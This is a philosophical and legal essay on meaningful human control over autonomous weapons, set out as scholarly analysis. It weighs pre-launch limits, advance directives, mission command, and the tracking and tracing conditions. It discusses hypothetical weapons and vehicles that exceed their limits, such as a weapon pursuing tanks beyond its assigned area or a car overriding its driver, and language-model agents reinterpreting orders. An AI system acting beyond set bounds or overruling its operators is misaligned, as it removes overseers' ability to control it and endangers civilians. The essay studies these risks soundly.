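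| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks | Attacks without a separate activation |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 | 11 |
| Each target | 8 | 6 |
| Shots close together in time and space (Kwik's method) | 5 | 3 |
| Each activation | 2 | 0 |

Kwik presumably counts five attacks by treating the platoon as one and each tank on its own route as another. Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) argues that counting every shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, while counting every activation as one would permit a great deal of unsupervised violence. By Kwik's count, the commander has broken Roff and Moyes's rule three times that afternoon, unless a single order naming four tanks can count as four orders, which Roff and Moyes do not address.

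*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats each time a weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, but holds that every such attack begins when a human activates the weapon. One activation can therefore start many attacks, and the user must assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, including restricting targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A commander may weigh the military advantage of several strikes together if they belong to one finite operation, such as destroying several radars in an attack on a single air-defence system. The ICRC shares Roff and Moyes's concern about information but, unlike them, does not require a new order for each attack.

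Sari objects that nobody can complete the assessment at activation, because the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object the weapon will hit, and nobody yet knows which object that will be. One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. People decide in advance that such radars are lawful targets, but the weapon determines that a particular emitter is one of them. Sari concludes that either every autonomous weapon is unlawful or machines may do part of the verifying.

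Roff and Moyes face the same choice if each target is a separate attack. That choice may be less stark than Sari suggests, because Article 57 requires only what is feasible. The ICRC could reply that a careful assessment at activation, within tight limits, is all the verification the law requires.

### Starting from weapons already in use

A year before Roff and Moyes's paper, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre started instead from weapons that armed forces use without controversy, and asked what kind of control people have over them. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they argued that a definition excluding such weapons would be impractical and would miss whatever is new about autonomy. One such definition, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2014, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of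 the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked that awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back.

They settled on three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
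3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

The second component resembles Roff and Moyes's requirement of accurate information, and the third largely overlaps with their phase before hostilities. But Horowitz and Scharre do not require any means of intervention after launch, so a missile that nobody can recall may meet their standard. They expect accountability to follow from the three components and do not list it as a fourth. They also leave open the level at which people must exercise control, and say that even a commander who sets the rules of engagement exercises it in a sense. Roff and Moyes answer that question with their tactical rule. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, took no position at the UN talks on whether states should adopt the concept.

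If a test of meaningful human control starts from accepted weapons, none of them can fail it. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with human-supervised automatic defences, and say that these systems have operated for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness. Yet Patriot is one of these systems, and they cite its 2003 shootings as a real case of what people fear, that a weapon will hit the wrong target and nobody will be accountable. If Patriot illustrates the problem, long acceptance is poor evidence that people had meaningful control.

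### A ban in disguise?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that requiring control over "individual attacks" fails the practical test that Horowitz and Scharre set. Wood calls some versions of the requirement bans in disguise, because no weapon that runs unsupervised can qualify if people must take part in each attack or oversee it. Wood adds that the requirement would exclude missile defences and "active protection systems", which protect vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets. It could also exclude munitions that scatter several warheads, since each warhead might count as an individual attack and nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which the warheads will disperse.

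The argument about scattered warheads fails because one attack may include several targets. Article 36 accepted this in 2013, as Roff and Moyes did later, and Wood concedes in a footnote that the legal term can cover a larger, concerted effort. A commander who fires such a munition at a known artillery battery has therefore ordered one attack. Roff and Moyes also don't clearly require anyone to watch the attack. An unsupervised weapon that searches the small valley for ten minutes could satisfy all four of their elements, so their rule does not ban every weapon of this kind.

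Missile defences are a more serious problem for Roff and Moyes. A ship's gun that fires at a salvo of missiles arriving together may be carrying out one attack. But if the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode all day, and missiles arrive at noon and again at dusk, the gun moves from one attack to another without anyone ordering the second. The ICRC reports that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, so these defences seem to be more closely supervised than Wood suggests. Still, a person who could have stopped the gun has not ordered it to fire. Wood is right on this point, because Roff and Moyes did not exempt weapons that fire only at incoming munitions, though they could have done so on the grounds that missiles carry no civilians.

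The charge of disguise is less fair. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that defining meaningful human control should be central to efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch has said that only a ban can guarantee such control. Wood quotes both but thinks people can exercise enough control through the limits they set before launch.

### Processes and rules

Roff's 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law offers a way around Wood's objection. Roff writes that meaningful human control consists of processes and rules that people create, and denies that it ever meant physical control. On this view, nobody needs to be present when a weapon fires. Roff imagines a combat aircraft that, by itself, flies to set coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses and fires a missile, and flies home, and says that such an aircraft could be completely permissible. Roff also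 explains Moyes's "level of attack" as a way to limit weapons in time and space, for instance by confining them to an area or restricting their size and power.

Much of this fits the 2016 paper, in which Roff and Moyes asked how designers could provide for human control when parts of a system may "operate outside of human physical control". Most of their proposals for the phases before and after fighting are procedures, and even the ban on moving between attacks governs orders rather than who fires the weapon. But the 2024 essay omits that ban, which is the most demanding rule in the 2016 paper. The imaginary aircraft deals with one threat and returns to base. If it met another threat an hour later and 100 kilometres away, the 2016 rule would almost certainly require a new human order, which a boundary drawn on a map does not supply. Roff also holds that the American phrase "appropriate human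 judgment" means essentially the same as meaningful human control, but the phrase does not tie that judgement to each attack.

Moyes took a stricter position in March 2016, a month before the joint paper. In a contribution to an ICRC meeting, quoted by Sari, Moyes argued that a machine may not identify and attack a military objective unless people apply legal judgement to "an attack on that specific military objective at that time". Read literally, this would forbid the Harpy, because nobody knows at launch which radar will switch on. It is also close to the position that Wood attacks. Roff's later account could allow the Harpy if its users confined it to a small enough area for a short enough time. The joint paper can support either conclusion because it does not define the size of an attack.

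## Control set before launch: weapons that run without supervision

The people who launch a Harpy, a munition that hunts for enemy radars, make all the human decisions about its target before launch. Their control over the strike depends on whether a decision made hours earlier can still count as theirs when the weapon hits.

### Deciding early and deciding late

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) divides human control by its timing. People exercise *prior control* before a morally difficult situation arises and *real-time control* while it is happening. In one example, a drone surveys an area from low altitude. Under real-time control, a supervisor who sees civilians on the video decides whether to send the drone higher to protect their privacy. Under prior control, somebody sets a rule before takeoff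 against flying low over civilians, and the drone follows it throughout the flight.

The supervisor knows who is on the ground but may have only seconds to choose. Writing the rule in advance leaves time to think and take advice, but the writer must guess what the drone will come across, and earlier guesses are less accurate. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Armed forces often can't rely on real-time control alone, because an enemy may jam the radio link, events may move too fast, or a swarm may contain more machines than there are people to steer them.

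Eight soldiers tested a simulated mission for the project, walking on a treadmill through a virtual town with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that human control mattered but that they did not want to have to approve many of the robots' activities. They also said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. A sample of eight can't settle much, but these soldiers experienced both sides of the trade-off.

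Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but may not make one itself. They test this rule on three naval weapons. With a guided torpedo, the people who launched it at a ship made the moral decision to hit that ship. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, so people have chosen the type of ship but not the particular ship. The hardest case is an uncrewed vessel programmed to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat. They conclude that no clear boundary divides these cases, and that experts must judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

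The vessel seems to differ from the mine in an important way. A ship's sound is a physical property, and a person can check beforehand which ships share it. Whether a ship is a threat depends partly on its crew's intentions, and nobody can list in advance everything the software might classify as a threat. The setting can make "threat" less vague. Goalkeeper, a Dutch anti-missile gun similar to Phalanx, fires automatically only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, so "threat" has almost exactly one meaning there. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want to confine autonomy to contexts that people specify beforehand. This would in effect ban any weapon for which no context is acceptable.

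### What a commander can settle in advance

Wood argues in detail that such restrictions can be enough, and regards a demand for human involvement in every attack as a disguised ban. The argument depends on commanders acting in good faith and knowing what their weapons do poorly.

Control before launch starts with the weapon's hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Next, the commander chooses a place and time when the people and objects that the weapon must not hit are likely to be elsewhere, and can set it to switch itself off after an hour. The targeting parameters then specify the profile a target must match, the sensors that must agree, the confidence the software must reach before it fires, and any markings that put an object off limits. Each restriction reduces what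 the weapon can do, until what remains is close to what the commander wants.

Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. Descriptions of humans as in, on or off the loop usually refer to the firing loop. Wood argues that control depends on the policy loop, so a commander who set the rules competently has meaningful control even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires.

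### The tank and the bulldozer

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors respond to a vehicle's shape, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. Wood suggests several ways to use it responsibly, and the table adds dangers that would remain after each one.

| Restriction | What it rules out | What could still go wrong |
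|---|---|---|
| Radar, sound and vibration must all match | Cars | Bulldozers and farm machines match too |
| No farmland or building sites in the search area | Heavy machines at their usual work | A machine travelling between sites |
| Launch only at night | Most civilian drivers | A crew clearing rubble after dark |
| Automatic shutdown after an hour | Vehicles that arrive later | Vehicles that arrive within the hour |
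| A camera must also confirm the target | Machines that look unlike tanks | Fog, smoke or darkness hides the difference |

Restricting where and when a weapon operates can greatly reduce the share of civilian vehicles among its possible targets, even with the same sensors. Suppose that six enemy tanks are in the search area and four bulldozers work there by day. Four in ten of the vehicles that match the target profile are then civilian. If the weapon is used only at night, when a single bulldozer comes out one night in ten, the civilian share over many nights falls to one in 61, or less than 2 percent. Patriot crews in 2003 had a much less favorable mix, with friendly aircraft far outnumbering enemy missiles.

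Adding sensors helps less than one might expect. Wood says that reliability rises when several kinds of sensor must agree, but a bulldozer passes all three of the original tests simply because it is big, loud and heavy. A camera would supply a different kind of evidence, but the commander might need an infrared one, because Wood would send the weapon in the dark, when ordinary cameras work badly. Wood also notes that a tank on soft ground may produce so little vibration that the operator has to switch the seismic sensor off.

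The commander also has to know, from reconnaissance and familiarity with local habits, that bulldozers are kept in at night. No setting on the weapon can replace that knowledge. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat this as a test of prior control, requiring that the people who exercise it be able to predict the moral situation accurately enough.

### Extending a person's will or taking it over

Suppose a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do so. Wood calls such a weapon a *will-extending* system, because each armoured vehicle it hits is one the commander wanted to hit. The description applies only if the commander is competent, since someone who doesn't know that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks can't reliably use it to carry out their intentions.

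A *will-offloading* system leads people to substitute a machine's judgement for their own. Wood's typical example is decision-support software, because its users start deliberating only after seeing its recommendation. They may defer to the software because it has processed more information than they could. Wood concludes that such software, though it cannot fire a weapon, may create greater moral and legal hazards than an unsupervised weapon.

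The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza make that worry credible, but Wood compares a careful commander with a careless analyst. An analyst could write down what would justify a strike before looking at the software's list, and a commander could launch an autonomous weapon with the manufacturer's default settings into an area that planning software proposed. Wood accepts that decision-support systems do not always take over their users' will. By the same reasoning, autonomous weapons do not always extend it, so an inquiry would have to find out who did the thinking before launch.

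### Signing for a machine in advance

Requiring a written record is one way to make that inquiry possible. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The directive would govern a machine while people cannot communicate with it or intervene.

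Before signing the directive, the commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that acts too fast for anyone to follow, and speed up that of an undersea patrol with long uneventful stretches. The directive would describe the machine and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather that suit it, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised, and specify what the machine must record for later review.

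Devitt also takes the conditions for a valid directive from medicine. A patient's directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts over time, and misleading information can undermine it. A commander would likewise have to be free from coercion, well informed and able to reason about probabilities. If others showed the commander only facts that suited their agenda, signing the directive would not make the commander morally responsible.

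Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent also has a poor record. Extensive evidence indicates that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and the conversations rarely cover what later happens. Devitt replies that autonomous systems can be limited to functions that can feasibly be planned for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement or depart from it.

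Limiting the weapon's functions is a good answer. Relying on its obedience is a weaker one, because obedience doesn't help when the directive's writer failed to foresee the situation. Doctors and relatives can interpret a medical directive at the bedside, but nobody can do the same for a weapon that is out of contact. A patient also has the authority to accept a risk to their own life, while a commander cannot consent on behalf of the civilians near a target. An advance control directive is useful for showing who decided and on what information, but the decision still needs a separate justification.

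### Replacing control with command

A second proposal borrows Devitt's phrase but gives machines more latitude. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace "control" with "command" in discussions of military robots. They argue that control implies a supervisor who can step in, which slows the machine and often requires a radio link that an enemy can disrupt. Their alternative is *mission command*, an approach that many Western armies say they follow. A commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. Armies call the independence they expect from subordinates "disciplined initiative".

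Devitt expects orders to machines to be more detailed than orders to people, with many decision paths authorised beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues would rather give the machine the commander's intent and let it choose the path. Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and requires a message with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When dust could reveal the vehicle's position, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

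Most people would probably want an ambulance to behave that way. But if Wood's anti-tank weapon is limited to D-14 and the tanks drive just beyond its edge while the link is down, the same reasoning could send the weapon after them, because the commander wanted them destroyed. It would then be operating in an area that nobody had checked for bulldozers. Wood's whole case depends on the weapon keeping to its restrictions when no one is there to enforce them.

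Hepworth and colleagues could reply that they also require certified bounds on a machine's behaviour, and that the 5 percent figure was only a threshold for reporting. That is reasonable, but a commander must then specify in the orders which limits the machine may exceed to serve the mission and which it may never exceed. For a weapon, the boundary of the search area and the shutdown time should surely be absolute. The arrangement comes closer to Devitt's detailed directive as more limits become absolute.

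### When the facts change after launch

Half an hour into the search of D-14, shells hit a nearby road and a crew arrives with a bulldozer to clear it. The commander hears about the crew but has no way to recall the weapon, and so cannot meet the legal duty to call off an unlawful attack.

Wood's general answer is that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody fully controls outcomes. The comparison works for a delay of seconds, but over several hours in a contested area a relevant change becomes likely, and the commander should expect it. Wood agrees that precautions must become more extensive as the gap between launch and impact grows, but denies that the gap alone can destroy control.

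The ICRC asks commanders to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. On that standard, a commander who launches during heavy shelling should have thought of repair crews. The ICRC also wants new rules to require effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon or, where necessary, make it destroy or neutralise itself. It would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's legal protection can change very quickly, for example when a soldier surrenders. This is less of a problem for weapons that target tanks, which usually remain lawful targets all night.

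The law does not say how long a prior decision stays valid. Sari cites a 2021 study by Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which left open how far ahead people may make the required assessments, how long those assessments remain valid after activation, and whether anyone must keep them up to date.

No single time limit could suit every weapon, because a decision depends on several facts that go out of date at different rates. In D-14, the tanks will still be military vehicles next month, but the farmers will be indoors only until about dawn, and repair crews may be absent only until the next bombardment. If an attack may last only as long as the commander's information stays accurate, the weapon should shut down when the first of these facts is due to go out of date. That limit would allow long missions against targets such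 as warships in empty seas and very short ones near a town. A directive could list each fact with its expiry time, but Devitt's outline has no such entry.

### Is accepting a risk a form of control?

Suppose the weapon destroys the repair crew's bulldozer. Wood would say that the commander still had meaningful control, provided that the commander knew such a mistake could happen and took precautions. The commander is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside and judging the risk acceptable. If civilians die, the soldier still controlled the grenade, though not everything that followed from throwing it.

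The case for control set before launch is convincing about responsibility, because the commander chose the weapon, the place and the time, and can answer for those choices. If any risk in an action ruled out control, people would have control over almost nothing they do.

The problem with Wood's account is that it sometimes requires very little for control. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air "very clearly" has meaningful control over the gun and is using it in a criminal way. If so, knowing that someone had control tells us almost nothing about whether an attack was acceptable. Wood seems to accept this, since we can still condemn the attack on other legal and moral principles. But Wood also requires users to be able to foresee their weapon's effects reasonably well, and the person firing into the air has no idea where the bullets will land. The two statements are hard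 to reconcile, and the foresight requirement is closer to what campaigners and governments have meant by "meaningful".

Under that requirement, accepting a risk counts as control only if the person knows roughly how large the risk is. The soldier knows the grenade's blast radius and can see the building. The commander of the anti-tank weapon may also know enough if reconnaissance has found one bulldozer in ten nights. A commander who knows only that the weapon "may confuse" some vehicles, and uses it in a district nobody has watched, has accepted a risk of unknown size. That commander can take the blame afterwards but had little influence over whether anything would go wrong.

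The analogy also leaves out a difference in how the two weapons fail. A grenade scatters fragments at random around the place where it lands. The anti-tank weapon searches for whatever matches its profile, so it may find a bulldozer anywhere in the square. A larger search area therefore makes the same flaw more likely to cause harm.

### Weapons that learn in the field

Wood makes one firm exception, for weapons that keep learning after launch. These probably should not be used at all, because Wood's argument depends on people having ultimate control over the program the weapon runs. If the weapon revises its criteria for identifying a tank during the mission, the commander's parameters no longer describe what it will attack, and the policy loop has changed with no person in it.

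The exception fits awkwardly with Wood's claim that people still control weapons that are somewhat unpredictable, such as those that scatter fragments. The best way to reconcile them is to ask what the user can know beforehand. Nobody can predict where each fragment will go, but tests establish how far fragments travel and how densely they fall. If a weapon learns in the field, it may have changed by the time it fires, so the test results may no longer apply. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, warning that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

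A ban on learning in the field might still fail to cover systems built on language models. The agents Davidovic describes can change their behaviour without retraining, because they store earlier observations and consult them when interpreting an order. In one example, an agent has stored the observation that tree shade altered the apparent colour of a certain type of enemy vehicle, so it may proceed at a lower level of confidence. Two situations that look the same to an observer can then produce different results, and the observer may be unable to tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

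Davidovic writes about agents that combine battlefield data, not about the software inside a munition. If a weapon contained such an agent, however, a confidence threshold would no longer be the kind of fixed restriction Wood relies on. Ordinary code that the agent cannot alter could enforce the threshold, the shutdown time and the boundary of the search area. Hardware limits would be the most secure, because the weapon could not fly further than its fuel allowed even if the agent reinterpreted an order.

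## Control as responsiveness to human reasons: tracking and tracing

Limits that a commander sets before launch can link a human decision to a strike hours later. Wood judges that link by asking whether the weapon extends the commander's will. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more demanding test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They hold that people control a system only if it responds to the relevant human reasons (*tracking*) and its actions can be traced to a person who understands them (*tracing*). Both conditions come from a theory of responsibility for ordinary human actions.

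### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for what they do if genes, upbringing and circumstances cause their actions. Compatibilists think they can, if they have the right kind of control. This view suits a theory of autonomous machines because it does not make responsibility depend on a special human power exempt from ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it.

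In 1998 the compatibilists John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsibility requires what they called *guidance control*. They set two conditions on the "mechanism", the process that leads a person to act.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that if there were strong reasons to act differently, the person would recognise and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street, know that helping would be safe, and still be unable to leave the house. That person recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. A moderately responsive mechanism can still fail to respond on some occasions.

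The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons that are somebody else's. People make a mechanism their own by recognizing that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. Both beliefs must rest on proper evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because they chose to rely on chance.

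Fischer and Ravizza were describing mental processes within one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these processes to include tools. When a soldier acts through a weapon, the weapon's sensors and software are part of the process that leads to the action, so the tracking and tracing conditions apply to people and equipment together.

### The two conditions

Tracking extends the idea of responsiveness to machines. It requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate people from the result.

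The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which whether a person knows something depends on what they would believe if the facts were different. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows last year's match, which Federer won. A viewer who mistakes it for the live match concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win, but the viewer did not know it, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Similarly, a targeting system tracks the presence of children only if it would register any who were there and would not register any if there were none. The system must also respond to the reasons of the people using it, so if the children's presence gives those people a reason to hold fire, it has to hold fire.

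A weapon can perform well in tests without tracking the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, that sorted new photographs correctly. It was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An anti-tank weapon could similarly pass its trials by detecting large vehicles if every large vehicle on the test range was a tank.

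Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements:

1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects.

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for cases like a drunk driver, who may be unable to make responsible choices at the time of the crash but was responsible earlier, when choosing to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases with several people and a machine. For example, an airline pilot relies on a collision-avoidance system that can steer the aircraft away from danger. The pilot should check beforehand, or have somebody else check, that the system will allow them to do what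 they ought to do. If the pilot skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that omission. If the pilot did everything right but an engineer or inspector did not, responsibility may trace back to the engineer or inspector. Designers must not make the check needlessly difficult.

### Meeting one condition and failing the other

Wood's anti-tank weapon, which mistakes bulldozers for tanks, can satisfy tracing but fail tracking. Suppose a commander knows about the flaw, accepts that others will blame them for any mistake, and launches the weapon by day without checking for building sites. Tracing holds because the commander understands both the weapon and their own responsibility. But a bulldozer in the area would be a strong reason not to fire, and neither the weapon nor the commander's plan would respond to it, so tracking fails even if no bulldozer appears.

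In the reverse case, the weapon reliably holds fire when civilians are near. Its programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Even if the weapon behaves well for years, tracing fails because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this split between programmers and commanders to show how a responsibility gap can arise when nobody intends misuse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position, since it had the authority to fire but its training had taught it to trust software whose weaknesses it did not know.

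A system can also meet both conditions and still do something terrible. In another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They say that tracking holds because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though these are the wrong ones. They conclude that meaningful human control is not sufficient for acceptable use.

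That is plausible as a claim about blame, but it oddly implies that commanders have more control when they ask less of a weapon. Suppose two commanders launch the same crude weapon at the same village. One wants to hit only the tanks there, while the other does not care who dies. The weapon does everything the indifferent commander wants but may not do what the careful one wants, so by this measure the indifferent commander has more control.

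### Control without an operator

Neither condition requires an operator to touch or even watch the system. A system can satisfy tracking by responding to the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators. For example, an automated car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger is in a hurry responds to the public authority's reasons, not the passenger's. Tracing can lead back to someone who finished their work long before the event.

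Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view of Peter Asaro and others that each attack needs an operator who makes a "near-time decision" to start it. They partly agree with M. Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch it, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general who is ordered to consider all this may still be unable to do it. People who depend on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the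 results, which would undermine the other requirement of tracing.

Their doubts about tracking concerned the machines themselves. They agreed with critics that robots could not follow the reasoning the law requires about necessity, distinction and proportionality. They also thought robots could not adjust to everything that matters morally on a battlefield, such as the difference between a civilian and one who seems to have joined the armed resistance. They concluded that a robot able to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

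This judgement concerned the robots of 2018, and better software could overturn part of it. Proportionality may be a more lasting difficulty. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) finds that cases in which reasons do not settle what to do cause problems for both tracking and tracing. Deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a radar station may be such a case. Two conscientious commanders could weigh the same facts and decide differently without either being mistaken. A machine could then follow one commander's decision, but it would have no uniquely correct answer to track.

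People can also make tracking easier by changing a system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Wood's commander similarly keeps the anti-tank weapon away from farmland.

### Near and distant reasons

An action usually has many reasons, and designers need to know which of them a system should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons on a scale from "proximal" (near) to "distal" (distant). For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home early to be fresh for work. Near reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the action, while distant ones take effect through nearer ones. Laws and social values are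 at the far end, and may belong to people other than the driver. A reason's place on the scale depends only on its order relative to the others, so the intention to avoid a crater is still the nearest reason for a turn even if a person steering a vehicle on Mars has to wait 14 minutes for it to respond.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to near reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked, but it did not respond to the driver's more distant aim of arriving safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had no way to detect that the driver was not ready to take over, so it did not pull into the emergency lane after its warnings went unanswered. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a system respond to these more distant reasons.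 They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then sketch a policy with two rules. The system responds to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and it responds to the nearest reason that passes this test. In their fictional example, a tired driver tries to speed past an accident. His car takes over, stops and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home. They do not recommend this car, and they accept that another policy could give more weight to the driver's wishes.

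The same two rules could be dangerous in a weapon. Under them, as under mission command, Wood's anti-tank weapon could leave square D-14 to chase fleeing tanks, because destroying the tanks is a more distant reason than staying inside the square. The weapon would stay inside only if the system also took account of the still more distant reason for the boundary, which is to protect civilians. The scale helps designers notice such conflicts, but distance alone is a poor guide to which reason should take priority.

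### Motives and good reasons

The puzzle of the indifferent commander depends on the difference between two meanings of "reason". In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) separates *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. A person who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp found that other writers on tracking, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, had described it in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. The two readings lead to different conclusions when a weapon encounters a civilian road crew.

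| What happens | Does the weapon follow the commander's motives? | Does it follow the good reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander wants to spare the crew, but the weapon fires | No | No |
| The commander does not care about the crew, and the weapon fires | Yes | No |
| The commander mistakes the crew for soldiers, and the weapon fires as ordered | Yes | No |
| The commander orders the strike, but the weapon recognises the crew and holds fire | No | Yes |

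Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because guidance control does. A drug addict has motives, such as the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will supply it, but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons to stop. If the theory of tracking is justified by this account of responsibility, it has to use the same kind of reason. On this reading, the indifferent commander's weapon fails tracking, which removes the puzzle.

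The revision creates a problem for writers who had used tracking to identify who is responsible, on the theory that a person controls a system if it follows that person's reasons. On many moral theories, normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they do not belong to anyone in particular. For a classical utilitarian, the suffering that a crash would cause gives the driver, the designer and the regulator the same reason to prevent it. A car that responds to this reason responds to all three equally, so tracking cannot single out one of them as responsible.

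Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with most versions of consequentialism. They could return to motives and give up the support of guidance control. Or they could assign responsibility through tracing alone, without tracking, the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

The third option is the most convincing, but it turns tracking into a requirement that the system behave well. The last row of the table describes a weapon that overrules its commander. A machine that always did the right thing, whatever anybody wanted, would satisfy tracking perfectly without any person influencing it. Only tracing would still require human involvement.

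### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Tracing is meant to prevent responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and the philosopher Frank Hindriks deny that such gaps exist. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a *control gap*, and they set out the full argument in *Artificial agents* (2024).

They define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it can be done. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and the definition contradicts itself.

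They think apparent gaps have two ordinary explanations. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases somebody is indirectly to blame, but people have not looked far enough back to find them. In Trabucco's example of a drone that fired while its operator was still deliberating, they would presumably look at the engineers who let the software treat silence as permission and the officials who accepted it. If those people were negligent, they are to blame even though they were nowhere near the strike.

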